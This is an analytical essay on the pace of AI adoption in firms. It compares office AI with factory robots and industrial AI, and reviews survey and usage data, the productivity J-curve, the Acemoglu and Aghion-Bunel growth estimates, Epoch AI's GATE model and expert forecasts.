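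American plants may pay more than Chinese ones for robots with the same abilities. Armstrong said that deploying a robot in China costs a fraction of what it does in the US because China has a dense network of toolmakers and equipment suppliers. In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission banned imports of humanoids and other advanced robots from China, which closed off one source of cheaper machines.

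Workers may also resist more than they did in the earlier field studies. Hyundai employees in South Korea went on strike in July 2026 to demand a say in how the company uses robots.

GXO, a logistics company, has the most ambitious plan of any user. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reports that GXO aims to put up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids into warehouses over four years if trials succeed. GXO would pay for the robots as a service instead of buying them. If small manufacturers could get similar terms for short periods, they would no longer need an anchor job to justify a purchase, and the supplier would carry more of the risk that a robot stands idle. But even at the maximum, GXO would add an average of 250 humanoids a year, while factories install more than 600,000 industrial robots annually.

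## AI in companies: where the same obstacles appear and where they do not

An office worker can start using an AI chatbot in a web browser within minutes, while a humanoid robot must be built, pass a safety review and be given a place on the production line before it can work in a car plant. If integration slows AI software as it slowed robots, the delay should come after people first use the software. It should affect how much work the software does and what happens when a company builds it into a process.

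### How many firms use AI

According to the Census Bureau, 25.0% of American businesses with employees used AI in the two weeks to 1 November 2026, up from 17.3% a year earlier. Kent Applied, a consultancy, lists the bureau's figures in full on its web page *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Only 1.3% of American firms used robots in 2022.

The survey counts a firm as an AI user if it used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks, so writing one advertisement with a chatbot is enough. It leaves out farms and businesses without employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10% of firms, some 117,000, answered the survey's special AI questions last winter. Managers may also not know when staff use chatbots on personal accounts.

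The Census Bureau has twice changed its question about firms' use of AI. Until November 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% of firms said yes (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). Broader wording raised the share to about 18%. In October 2026 an executive order led the bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share went from 24.6% to 24.2%, so the new name seems to have confused few respondents.

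Between the two changes, the share of firms using AI rose by 42% in under eleven months. If growth continues at that speed on a logistic curve and every firm eventually uses AI, the share would take about nine years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. If only half of firms ever use AI, it would take about six years. The rough fit for the world's industrial robots gave 29 years for the same rise.

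Firms also predict their own use fairly well. In late 2025, over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to a summary of a government working paper in the trade publication TechInformed. In 2023 firms had been too optimistic, expecting use to grow by over a quarter when it grew by 14%.

Other measures of AI use are much higher because they cover different people and count different things. The payments company Ramp records which of its business customers pay for AI, which misses free tools and AI features inside other software (FRED Blog, *Which businesses are using AI technology?*, 2026). *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's figure with a McKinsey survey in which 36% of respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) uses a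 survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) also includes a survey of individual workers.

| Measure | Who it covers | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, November 2026 | American firms with employees | AI in any function in the past two weeks | 25% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | Ramp's business customers | A payment for AI that month | 55.9% |
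| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | Executives in four countries | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |
| Allen, November 2025 | American workers | Generative AI for work | About 41% |

The Census Bureau's figure comes closest to measuring the share of all American firms that use AI, but it gives a plumber with two employees the same weight as a national bank. Weighting by employment raised last winter's figure from 18% to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

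### How much of the work AI does

Most firms that use AI use it narrowly. The Census Bureau asked about 15 business functions, and 57% of AI-using firms used AI in three or fewer. Two-thirds used it only to help people with their tasks. Bonney and colleagues report that 71% of the firms that had replaced some tasks with AI had replaced only a small number.

The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. If the 41% of workers who use generative AI used it as much as these executives, people would spend about 1.5% of all working time using it. This figure understates the role of AI agents, which may work for an hour after an instruction that takes a minute to give.

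Company records show that AI use is growing quickly. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, which companies buy for their staff and manage centrally. All five researchers were employees or paid contractors of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the number of output tokens (pieces of text the system produced) rose sevenfold. Companies that already had the product in June 2025 increased their use about fourfold, which accounts for about half of the growth.

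Tokens are an imperfect measure of work, because longer answers raise the count even if staff do nothing more with them. The records also exclude personal accounts, OpenAI's other products and every competitor. Chatterji and colleagues could classify most workers' job titles only if the employer had recorded them, and they did not know how many people in each role never used the system. They conclude that "adoption is only the beginning of deployment".

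The Anthropic Economic Index covers a different set of users. According to Anthropic (2026), it draws on conversations with the chatbot Claude, mostly by consumers, and on requests sent to the model through an application programming interface (API), mostly by businesses' own software. It therefore excludes companies that use only other firms' models.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that in August 2025, 77% of business uses of Claude through the API involved automation, where the model completes a task with little back-and-forth, compared with about half of uses in the chatbot. The API figure is a share of use among companies that had already connected Claude to their software, so it doesn't measure how many companies automate. It had fallen sharply by February 2026, which PPC Land, a trade publication, attributes to a shift in how workflows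 were classified.

#### From a faster task to a more productive firm

Generative AI raised productivity by 20–60% in controlled trials and by 15–30% in workplace field experiments, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. But nine in ten executives in the four-country survey said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

Both findings can be right. If AI makes a person 25% faster at work that fills 4% of their week, they get about 1% more done, which a manager would hardly notice. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the following three years, about what the same calculation would give if people used AI somewhat more.

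In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas adds that experimenters choose well-defined tasks and often train the participants. In ordinary workplaces, employees choose what to use AI for, and only 36% of workers in a Boston Consulting Group survey felt properly trained. Over 70% of the experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed involved simple tasks, which also makes the experiments' results a poor guide to whole jobs.

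### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have proposed another reason why the effect of an important technology may be missing from productivity figures. Before a firm can benefit from the technology, it has to redesign procedures, train people and organise its data. Statisticians count the hours this takes as an input, but not the new procedures as output. Measured productivity therefore falls while firms invest in these changes and rises when the changes begin to increase output.

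A hypothetical firm employs 100 people who each make one unit a year. For two years it assigns ten of them to reorganise the work around a new AI system. The system begins to help in the second year, when the other 90 make 1.1 units each. In the third year the ten return to production, and all 100 make 1.2 units each.

| Year | People producing | Units made | Measured output per employee | Output per employee, counting reorganisation |
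|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First | 90 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Second | 90 | 99 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Third | 100 | 120 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The last column values an hour of reorganising the same as an hour of production. On that basis, productivity never falls, and it rises by 20% between the first and third years, compared with a measured rise of 33%. Official figures would at first not show the improvement and would later overstate its speed.

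Economists can use this theory to explain away almost any disappointing result, because a useless technology would also leave productivity flat. To tell whether the theory is right or the technology is useless, they need to look for the investment itself, and national statistics are a bad place to look. If firms with a fifth of all workers put 2% of their staff on reorganisation, national productivity would fall by only 0.4%, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

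### AI in American factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for the J-curve inside manufacturing firms, using data from before ChatGPT. They worked with the Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a mandatory survey of plants for 2021. The questions covered six functions, such as quality control and equipment maintenance, and specific technologies, such as machine vision. They also used records that cover about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017.

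*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8% of the about 28,500 plants in the 2021 survey used some AI. The intensity of use was only around 8%.

#### The early loss

The researchers combined each plant's answers into an index of AI use. Among otherwise similar plants in 2021, a plant that scored one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between a plant and the average) had 1.33% lower total factor productivity. When they compared each firm with itself between 2012 and 2017, the loss was about 2%.

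A third method, which gives a productivity loss of 44%, compares plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle to using AI with plants whose managers did not. The plants without this obstacle used about 8% more AI and were less productive. McElheran and colleagues attribute the productivity gap to the extra AI and scale it up to estimate the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use. If anything else made those plants less productive, the calculation magnifies that too.

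They tested for this in small-batch job shops and single-plant firms, two groups where expertise made no significant difference to AI use. Expertise made no significant difference to productivity in these groups either, which supports their reading. But the 44% applies only to plants that adopt AI because they happen to have the expertise, about 3% of the sample. These plants were much less likely than average to have highly digitised information. A forecaster should use the 1–2% estimates for typical adopters and treat the 44% as a warning about firms that are not ready.

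Mismeasurement alone does not seem to explain the losses. Plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods between production steps, bought more industrial robots and cut workers. "AI isn't plug-and-play," McElheran said in MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*. Warehouse managers also used the term "plug-and-play" to describe the machines they preferred during the pandemic.

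#### Recovery and age

Among firms still in business in 2021, those that had used AI in 2017 had grown faster in sales, employment and output per worker. Each additional standard deviation of AI use was associated with 0.8% more employment growth over a period when manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%. Among younger plants, it was also associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity.

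These figures leave out firms that failed, so they overstate what a manager could expect when adopting AI. McElheran and colleagues do not know what year each firm began using AI, so they cannot say how long the dip lasts.

Plants at least 25 years old suffered most of the early loss in productivity, while the estimated effect was positive for the youngest firms. After adopting AI, older plants gave up some of their management practices, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers and making sure everyone knew the production targets. Giving up these practices accounts for roughly half of their loss. Toyota removed robots in 2014 to protect the same kind of practical knowledge.

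The gap between older and younger firms resembles the difference between retrofitting an old factory and building a new one, although older firms have to change their habits as well as their equipment. If the gap also holds for newer AI, some of the gains will come from young firms taking business from older ones, which takes longer than upgrading software.

### Pay, hours and jobs

Few managers say that AI has changed how many people they employ. According to Tabarrok, 2.3% told the Census Bureau between November 2025 and February 2026 that AI had increased their workforce in the previous six months, and 2.0% said it had reduced it. Two years earlier, the shares were 2.8% and 2.6%. Those earlier figures are almost certainly shares of firms that used AI, because only about 5% of all firms used it then.

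Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar result for workers in Denmark. In a September 2025 review of the evidence, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe the economic effects there as negligible, at less than 1%.

The same review reports that companies in the United States that adopted AI reduced their hiring of people aged 22 to 25 by 13%. Industries such as information and finance use AI most, so some of the decline could come from conditions in those industries. At companies with ChatGPT Enterprise, early-career workers send eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in the same firm. This heavier use is compatible both with AI making junior workers more productive and with firms needing fewer of them.

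The largest effects are in online freelance markets, where demand for work such as writing and translation fell by 20–50%. A client who used to send a text to a freelance translator can send it to a chatbot instead, without changing any procedures or connecting any systems. These markets are therefore close to a test of AI's effects when no integration is needed. Inside traditional companies, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues often found little organisational change, even where individual workers gained.

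The Census Bureau's data support the same conclusion. Firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in changing their operations were more likely to report job cuts. Once *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* accounts for these two factors, the range of tasks for which workers use AI has no significant link to cuts. This is a correlation, and firms that planned to shrink may have reorganised for other reasons. But it suggests that counting chatbot users will not help much in forecasting employment.

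Surveys and usage records don't show what happens to a piece of work between the chatbot's answer and the finished product. The MIT team could trace something similar in a factory by asking what had happened to the person who ran the old machine. In an office, an observer would ask who checks the answer, how often they redo it, and what they do with any time they save.

### The factory obstacles one by one

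The table compares evidence on office AI, mostly from 2025 and 2026, with evidence on AI in manufacturing from before ChatGPT.

| Obstacle to robots | Office AI | AI in manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | Weak evidence | Clear evidence |
| Variation between jobs | No evidence | Clear evidence |
| Messy data | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
| Certification | No evidence | No evidence |
| Missing skills | Weak evidence | Clear evidence |
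| Old systems | No evidence | Weak evidence |

A robot workcell costs about the same for a small shop as for a large plant, so few small shops have one. Fixed cost is less of an obstacle to using chatbots. According to Willison, 23.3% of American firms with one to four employees used AI in the autumn of 2026, almost the same share as firms with 20 to 49. The share was 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees, a much smaller gap than for robots.

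A company's size matters more when it buys AI centrally. The median public company with ChatGPT Enterprise had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for other public companies. Adopters had also spent more in earlier years on administration, research and software, which Chatterji and colleagues take as a sign that these companies were better prepared to reorganise. In the manufacturing survey, cost was the most commonly cited barrier, named by 43% of plant managers.

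The price of the model may matter as little as the price of a robot arm. Appel and colleagues found that businesses used Claude more for expensive tasks than for cheap ones, and that price had only a weak influence on use. But they studied only existing customers, so their data left out any businesses that the price had deterred.

**Variation between jobs.** Office AI differs most from robots in the variety of tasks it can handle. At most small manufacturers that had robots, each robot performed a single operation. Chatterji and colleagues sorted ChatGPT Enterprise messages into 60 kinds of task, and no kind dominated. In a typical week, more than half of users asked for help with documentation or technical writing, and large shares used it for research, planning, legal work or data analysis. Accountants and engineers can use the same product and switch between their tasks at no extra cost.

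In job shops, which make goods in small batches, expertise in earlier forms of AI did not lead to more AI use, probably because each batch gave a machine-vision system too few examples to learn from. The general models of 2026 need fewer examples, so this finding may already be out of date.

**Scattered data.** None of the small Ohio manufacturers had brought its data together, and office AI seems to face a milder version of this problem. For complex tasks, a model needs information that may be scattered across a company's files or exist only in its employees' heads. Appel and colleagues think some firms will need costly work on their data before they can use AI for such tasks. They infer this from patterns of use and did not observe companies that tried and failed. The large losses at poorly digitised plants are consistent with their inference.

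The US Navy took four years to certify one robot's welds. Regulated industries are ahead in using AI, which suggests that approval does not hold back office AI in the same way. In the spring of 2026, 33.9% of finance and insurance firms used AI, compared with 19.8% of firms nationally, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Health care and social assistance is also slightly above average. Only about 1% of plant managers saw uncertainty about regulations or standards as a barrier.

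The survey data are weaker evidence than they look because they do not separate uses of AI that need approval from uses that do not. A hospital that writes letters with AI counts as a user even if it would need approval to let the same system make a diagnosis.

**Missing skills.** Starting to use a chatbot takes little skill, but using it well may take more, as the survey on training suggests. PPC Land reports that experienced Claude users succeed more often than newer ones. Practice may explain this, or people who get good results may be more likely to keep using it. Among manufacturing plant managers, 12% named expertise as a barrier, and 28% had trouble finding a use for AI. The Arizona company had a similar problem with its robot, taking almost seven years to find the right operation for it.

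Offices can run a chatbot on the computers they already have, so old equipment hardly affects whether they start using one. Factories that used AI were more likely than other factories to pay for cloud computing, but no more likely to have invested in their own computers and servers. McElheran and colleagues conclude that AI depends more on recent digital systems than on older ones.

Firms may also be avoiding the functions where old systems would cause trouble. Of the firms that use AI, 52% use it in sales and marketing, where a person can copy the result into an email or a document. Firms use it least in functions such as production, distribution and sourcing, which depend on machines, stock records and suppliers' systems.

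## What forecasts of AI's impact assume about adoption

Surveys and usage records describe how firms use AI today. To estimate AI's effect on productivity over ten years, a forecaster also has to assume how much more work firms will hand over to AI, and how soon. Some forecasters state this assumption as a number, some build it into a simulation, and others ask experts for a growth rate and leave adoption to their judgement.

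### Acemoglu's estimate

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, one of the economists behind the task model described earlier, estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The estimate, in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a result called Hulten's theorem. If costs fall in one part of the economy, national productivity rises by roughly the size of the saving multiplied by that part's share of GDP. For AI, this becomes

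Gain = exposed share of tasks × share of those worth automating × cost saving

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) traces Acemoglu's inputs to their sources. The exposed share, 19.9% of tasks weighted by GDP, comes from research on language models by Eloundou and colleagues, who counted a task as exposed if the technology could greatly reduce the time it takes. The share worth automating is the 23% that Svanberg and colleagues calculated for computer vision. For the saving in labour costs, Acemoglu averaged the results of two experiments, one with customer service staff (14%) and one with professional writers (40%), to get 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs in these tasks, so the saving is 14.4% of total costs.

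0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. He suggests a total gain of less than 0.53%.

Acemoglu accounts for adoption by assuming that after ten years AI will do the 23% of exposed tasks that are worth automating and none of the others. This is generous to AI in that no firm delays a profitable project or buys a system it ends up not using, but cautious in that the cost of a system never falls. The 23% estimate includes integration costs, but for a different technology and on the assumption that each firm builds its own system.

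Acemoglu's estimate depends on the share of exposed tasks that firms automate. With his other inputs unchanged, the 49% from Svanberg and colleagues' bare-bones case gives a ten-year gain of 1.4%. The 88% they found for systems shared across the whole economy gives 2.5%. Even if firms automated every exposed task, the gain would be 2.9%, or less than 0.3 points a year. Faster adoption alone therefore cannot turn Acemoglu's estimate into a boom. A forecaster who expects a boom has to believe that AI can do many more tasks or save much more on each.

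### Aghion and Bunel's reply

Aghion and Bunel used the same formula with different inputs. They started from a version of Acemoglu's estimate that assumes a slightly higher labour share and gives 0.7%.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of tasks | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
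| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |

Aghion and Bunel's result is 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's. In proportional terms, the difference in adoption accounts for about a third of the gap and the difference in exposure for about half. The 60% exposure figure comes from a study that gives no GDP shares, so Aghion and Bunel had to assume that exposed tasks are spread fairly evenly across the economy.

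Aghion and Bunel object that the 23% would hold for a decade only if AI systems never became cheaper. They combine Svanberg and colleagues' simulations of falling costs with an estimate that the cost of computing falls by 22% a year. At that rate, about half of the exposed tasks would be worth automating within ten years.

The objection is sound, but much of the cost of a working system goes to engineers, so the price of computing is a poor guide to that cost, as is the price of a robot arm. Engineering may be getting cheaper too. In one experiment that Aghion and Bunel cite, programmers with an AI assistant finished a task in 56% less time. A forecaster would still need evidence that whole projects have become cheaper.

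Aghion and Bunel also give a range, from 0.07 points a year with the lowest values they consider reasonable to 1.24 with the highest, which include 80% of exposed tasks being worth automating.

The saving per task is also uncertain. Filippucci, Gal and Schief, in *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”*, point out that someone who finishes a task in 40% less time can do 67% more of it in an hour, since 1/0.6 is 1.67. Both earlier papers treat a 40% time saving as a 40% gain, which understates large effects. Across seven studies, the average gain is 37% as reported and 57% after this correction.

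#### Borrowing the speed of electricity

In their second method, Aghion and Bunel assume that AI will raise productivity growth as much as an earlier technology did, instead of using the task formula. In Europe, labour productivity grew by 1.8% a year between 1899 and 1913 and by 3.1% between 1921 and 1932, when electricity was spreading through industry. In the United States, growth rose from 1.4% to 2.2% in the mid-1990s as computers and the internet spread. From these differences, they estimate that AI will add 0.8–1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. This attributes each acceleration entirely to one technology, although other things also changed between those periods.

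The method includes a lag. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity because factories had been designed around a central shaft that drove every machine. Owners benefited fully only after small electric motors let them arrange the machines to suit the work. Fitting a robot into an old plant presents the same problem.

Aghion and Bunel count the thirty years from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, so they expect the gains in the next few years. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put the gains in the early 2050s, and we can't tell from the history of electricity which starting date is right.

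Neither side has revised its estimate much. Acemoglu's paper kept the 0.66% when the journal *Economic Policy* published it in 2025, and Aghion and Bunel repeat the 0.8–1.3 points in *Ignore the doomsayers*, a later newspaper article with colleagues. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, compares Acemoglu's figure with one that Anthropic derived from records of how people use Claude. Anthropic's method gives 0.7–1.8 points a year within the same task framework. Those records can improve the estimate of what AI saves on a task, but they come from people who already use AI, so a forecaster still has to assume how many others will start using it.

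### How a lag changes growth

Aghion and Bunel expect the boost to growth to end once the whole economy has adopted AI, unless AI also speeds up the production of new ideas. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare a technology whose boost ends this way to the light bulb, which raised productivity growth while it spread. Once it had spread, output per hour stayed higher but grew no faster than before.

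For a technology of this kind, the length of the lag determines the size of the temporary boost. Suppose full use would raise output by 10% and use follows the logistic curve. Use grows fastest when it is halfway to its ceiling, gaining k/4 of the ceiling a year, so the peak addition to growth is 10% × k/4. Here k is about 4.4 divided by the number of years the technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling.

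| Years from 10% to 90% | Peak addition to growth | Average over the next decade, starting at 10% | Average over the next decade, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 points a year | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.03 |

The economy ends up 10% larger in every row. There would be a boom if adoption took five years, but if it took thirty, even the peak in added growth would be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations.

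The starting point matters more when the spread is slow. At the five-year speed, a technology completes almost the whole curve within a decade whether it starts at 1% or 10%. At the fifteen-year speed, starting at 1% instead of 10% cuts the decade's average gain by about three-quarters and delays the peak from seven and a half years away to nearly sixteen. Two forecasters who agree on the technology and the speed of its spread can therefore differ by a factor of four on the decade's average gain because they disagree about how far the technology has already spread.

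The calculation leaves out improvements in the technology during those years. If AI keeps getting better, the 10% grows and the boost lasts longer. The calculation also leaves out the early losses that McElheran and colleagues found at American factories, which would reduce growth at first.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

The research group Epoch AI starts from computing power instead of a list of exposed tasks. Its model, described in *GATE* (2025), simulates the world economy in three linked parts.

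In the first part, investment in chips, data centres and research produces "effective compute", the amount of computing available, adjusted for better algorithms. The second part turns effective compute into automation. Epoch AI ranks all tasks from simple to complex, and the share that AI can do rises as developers train larger models. A model can also do somewhat harder tasks, up to a limit, if it uses more computing while it works.

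The second part also calculates how much AI labour each task gets:

Digital workers on a task = computing assigned to the task / computing needed to match one person

For example, if matching one person at a task takes 10^15 operations a second and the economy assigns 10^21 to it, that task has a million digital workers. The third part combines their labor with human labor, machinery and a fixed resource such as land to produce output. Some of that output pays for more chips and research, and the loop repeats.

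#### Bottlenecks and missing frictions

Tasks in the model complement each other, so a shortage of one limits the value of having plenty of another. Epoch AI represents this with

T = (average of Tᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Tᵢ is the amount of task i that people and AI perform, T is the economy's effective supply of labour, and ρ is negative. A more negative ρ means tighter bottlenecks. The default is −0.65.

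Epoch AI assumes by default that workers can move freely to the tasks AI can't do, which it describes as a relatively aggressive assumption. If AI can do half of all tasks and has unlimited digital workers for them, effective labour rises to 5.8 times its original level when everyone moves to the remaining tasks. The only alternative Epoch AI offers is the opposite extreme, in which nobody can move and effective labour rises to 2.9 times its original level.

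The model includes obstacles to investment. The cost of adding computing or other capital rises disproportionately with the speed of investment, so the economy cannot build all its data centres at once. But in the model, once AI is capable of a task and computing is available, it can begin to do the task throughout the economy without any firm having to redesign a process, connect an old machine or find an integrator.

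The effect of this omission can be large. If AI could do half of all tasks but firms used it for only a tenth of them, effective labour would rise by 31% with free movement of workers, compared with almost sixfold if firms used AI for every task it could do.

Part of the reason is that one imaginary planner makes every decision in the model, choosing investment to maximise people's consumption over time. The planner knows how AI will develop, whereas Gent Machine did not know how long Tesla's orders would last. Epoch AI lists other omissions, including regulation, competition between AI companies, shortages of data and the difference between physical and cognitive tasks. It acknowledges that the last probably matters a great deal, since AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world. Because the model puts welding and bookkeeping on the same scale of complexity, it cannot show offices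 automating years before machine shops.

With its default settings, GATE predicts that the economy will grow by 23% in 2027. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls this "far too aggressive to be plausible" and reports that growth usually still accelerates massively even with much tighter bottlenecks. Epoch AI therefore developed optional settings that slow the predicted growth. In one, investors are unsure how much computing power is needed for automation. In another, AI developers invest less because they cannot capture all the benefits of their research. Both settings mainly affect investment in AI, and neither represents the work of introducing AI at a firm. GATE is more useful for studying how computing and investment reinforce each other than for predicting when AI will affect output.

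### What economists and forecasters expect

Economists can also account for adoption without a formula. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with a record of very accurate forecasts ("superforecasters") and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, with help from the Forecasting Research Institute.

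Participants first gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI's abilities in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and some robots can unload a dishwasher. In the moderate one, it can do almost all programming jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world. Participants were told that the scenarios described capabilities and that regulation, social norms or integration could delay real-world use.

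The economists saw a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress. Yet their median forecast for American GDP growth was 2.5% a year in both the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050, compared with about 2.4% recently.

| Economists' median forecast | Up to 2030 | Up to 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, all things considered | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| GDP growth, rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Total factor productivity growth, all things considered | 1.2% | 1.5% |
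| Total factor productivity growth, rapid scenario | 2.0% | 2.5% |

When the economists explained why capable AI would raise growth so little, they most often mentioned slow and uneven diffusion. Some pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect productivity. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, lists the economists' other reasons as the years needed to build power plants and data centres, ageing populations and trade wars.

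The forecasts contain an assumption about adoption, but readers can't infer it from the growth figures. In the rapid scenario, productivity growth up to 2050 is one percentage point higher than in the general forecast. In the logistic calculation, a technology that adds 10% to output and takes 11 years to spread adds one point a year to growth at its peak. A technology that adds 30% and takes 33 years has the same peak effect, so an economist with either in mind could give the same forecast.

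The economists' median forecast for productivity growth in the rapid scenario rises between the two periods. This suggests they expect AI to take much longer than five years to spread through the economy, or to keep improving long after it has overtaken people at most tasks. If the AI of 2030 spread within five years, its boost to growth would be almost over by 2045.

The scenarios also assume that part of the integration problem has been solved. Karger and colleagues count an ability as achieved only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. A robot that could work this well in any factory would have overcome many of the difficulties that machine shops described to the MIT team. Even so, economists expect skilled trades and industrial occupations to make up 8% of the labour force in 2050 in the rapid scenario, compared with 11% in their general forecast.

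Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long run came from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from beliefs about how soon it would arrive. Evidence on adoption could therefore narrow the disagreement, but it is unclear by how much, because the survey did not ask participants to forecast AI use separately, and they also disagreed about policy and about how people who lost their jobs would respond.

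The economists' medians also don't show how unsure they were. In the rapid scenario, their typical range for growth up to 2050 was 1% to 7%. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted completed the survey, and the economists among them were younger and more often European than those invited. Giving some answers more weight to correct for this made little difference.

Estimates from other models span much of the same range. Karger and colleagues cite a projection by Arnon, based on the Penn Wharton Budget Model, that AI will make the American economy 1.5% larger by 2035 and 3.7% larger by 2075. They also cite an estimate from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that AI could add 0.4–1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in countries highly exposed to AI. Those annual gains would compound to between 4% and 14% over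 the decade.

### Dates for what AI could do

Many AI forecasts predict the year in which AI will reach a certain ability. People sometimes mistakenly read the best-known survey of this kind as evidence of a long delay between AI reaching an ability and its wide adoption.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. A smaller group estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable by the same standard, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2116.

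The two dates, 69 years apart, are both forecasts of when machines could do the work, not when they would be adopted. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and the second defined full automation as the point when machines "could be built" to do every job. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) come close to treating the first date as the arrival of the technology and the second as the end of its spread when they write that full automation of labour requires "not just capability but also economic deployment".

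Grace and colleagues were surprised by the gap between the answers about occupations and tasks, which also appeared in their 2016 and 2022 surveys. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The researchers suspect that the wording affected the answers. People asked about occupations had first considered specific jobs such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made them more cautious. They may also have thought more about physical work. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have overlooked the instruction to disregard adoption, but the survey cannot show how many.

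Small changes in wording had large effects on answers elsewhere in the survey. On the task question, researchers asked for the probability by fixed years put the 50% date 34 years away, while those asked for the year at fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. The answers are also old, and AI has since reached some of the survey's mathematical milestones decades before the dates the researchers gave.

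A forecaster who used 69 years as the time from 10% to 90% adoption in the earlier example would get a peak of less than 0.2 points a year. That figure would rest on a survey that was not designed to estimate the speed of adoption.

A newer panel defines its target more precisely but still forecasts what AI will be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines artificial general intelligence as a system that is on sale and outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. It may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that such a system will exist before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

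That cost limit covers only the computing the system uses while it works. A system could meet the definition even if firms had not connected it to their records, or if it cost more than the staff it might replace. In those cases, output would begin to respond some years after the forecast date. Output could also respond before that date, because a firm can profit from AI that does half of a job well. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues see a similar weakness in exposure scores, which measure feasibility but ignore the economic, legal and social conditions that determine how fast firms adopt AI.

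### Start, speed and ceiling

Field studies and company records can supply three of the numbers the logistic calculation needs: the share of work AI already does, how fast that share rises, and the level at which it will stop rising.

A forecast should start from the share of work done with AI, rather than the share of firms that use it. Starting from the 25% of American firms that use AI would put the economy well past the slow early part of the adoption curve, but the survey evidence on hours suggests that people spend only about 1.5% of their working time using it. Aghion and Bunel's inputs imply that AI will eventually affect 30% of tasks (60% × 50%), so current use would be 5% of the eventual level. Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI will affect only 4.6% of tasks, so current use would already be about a third of that level.

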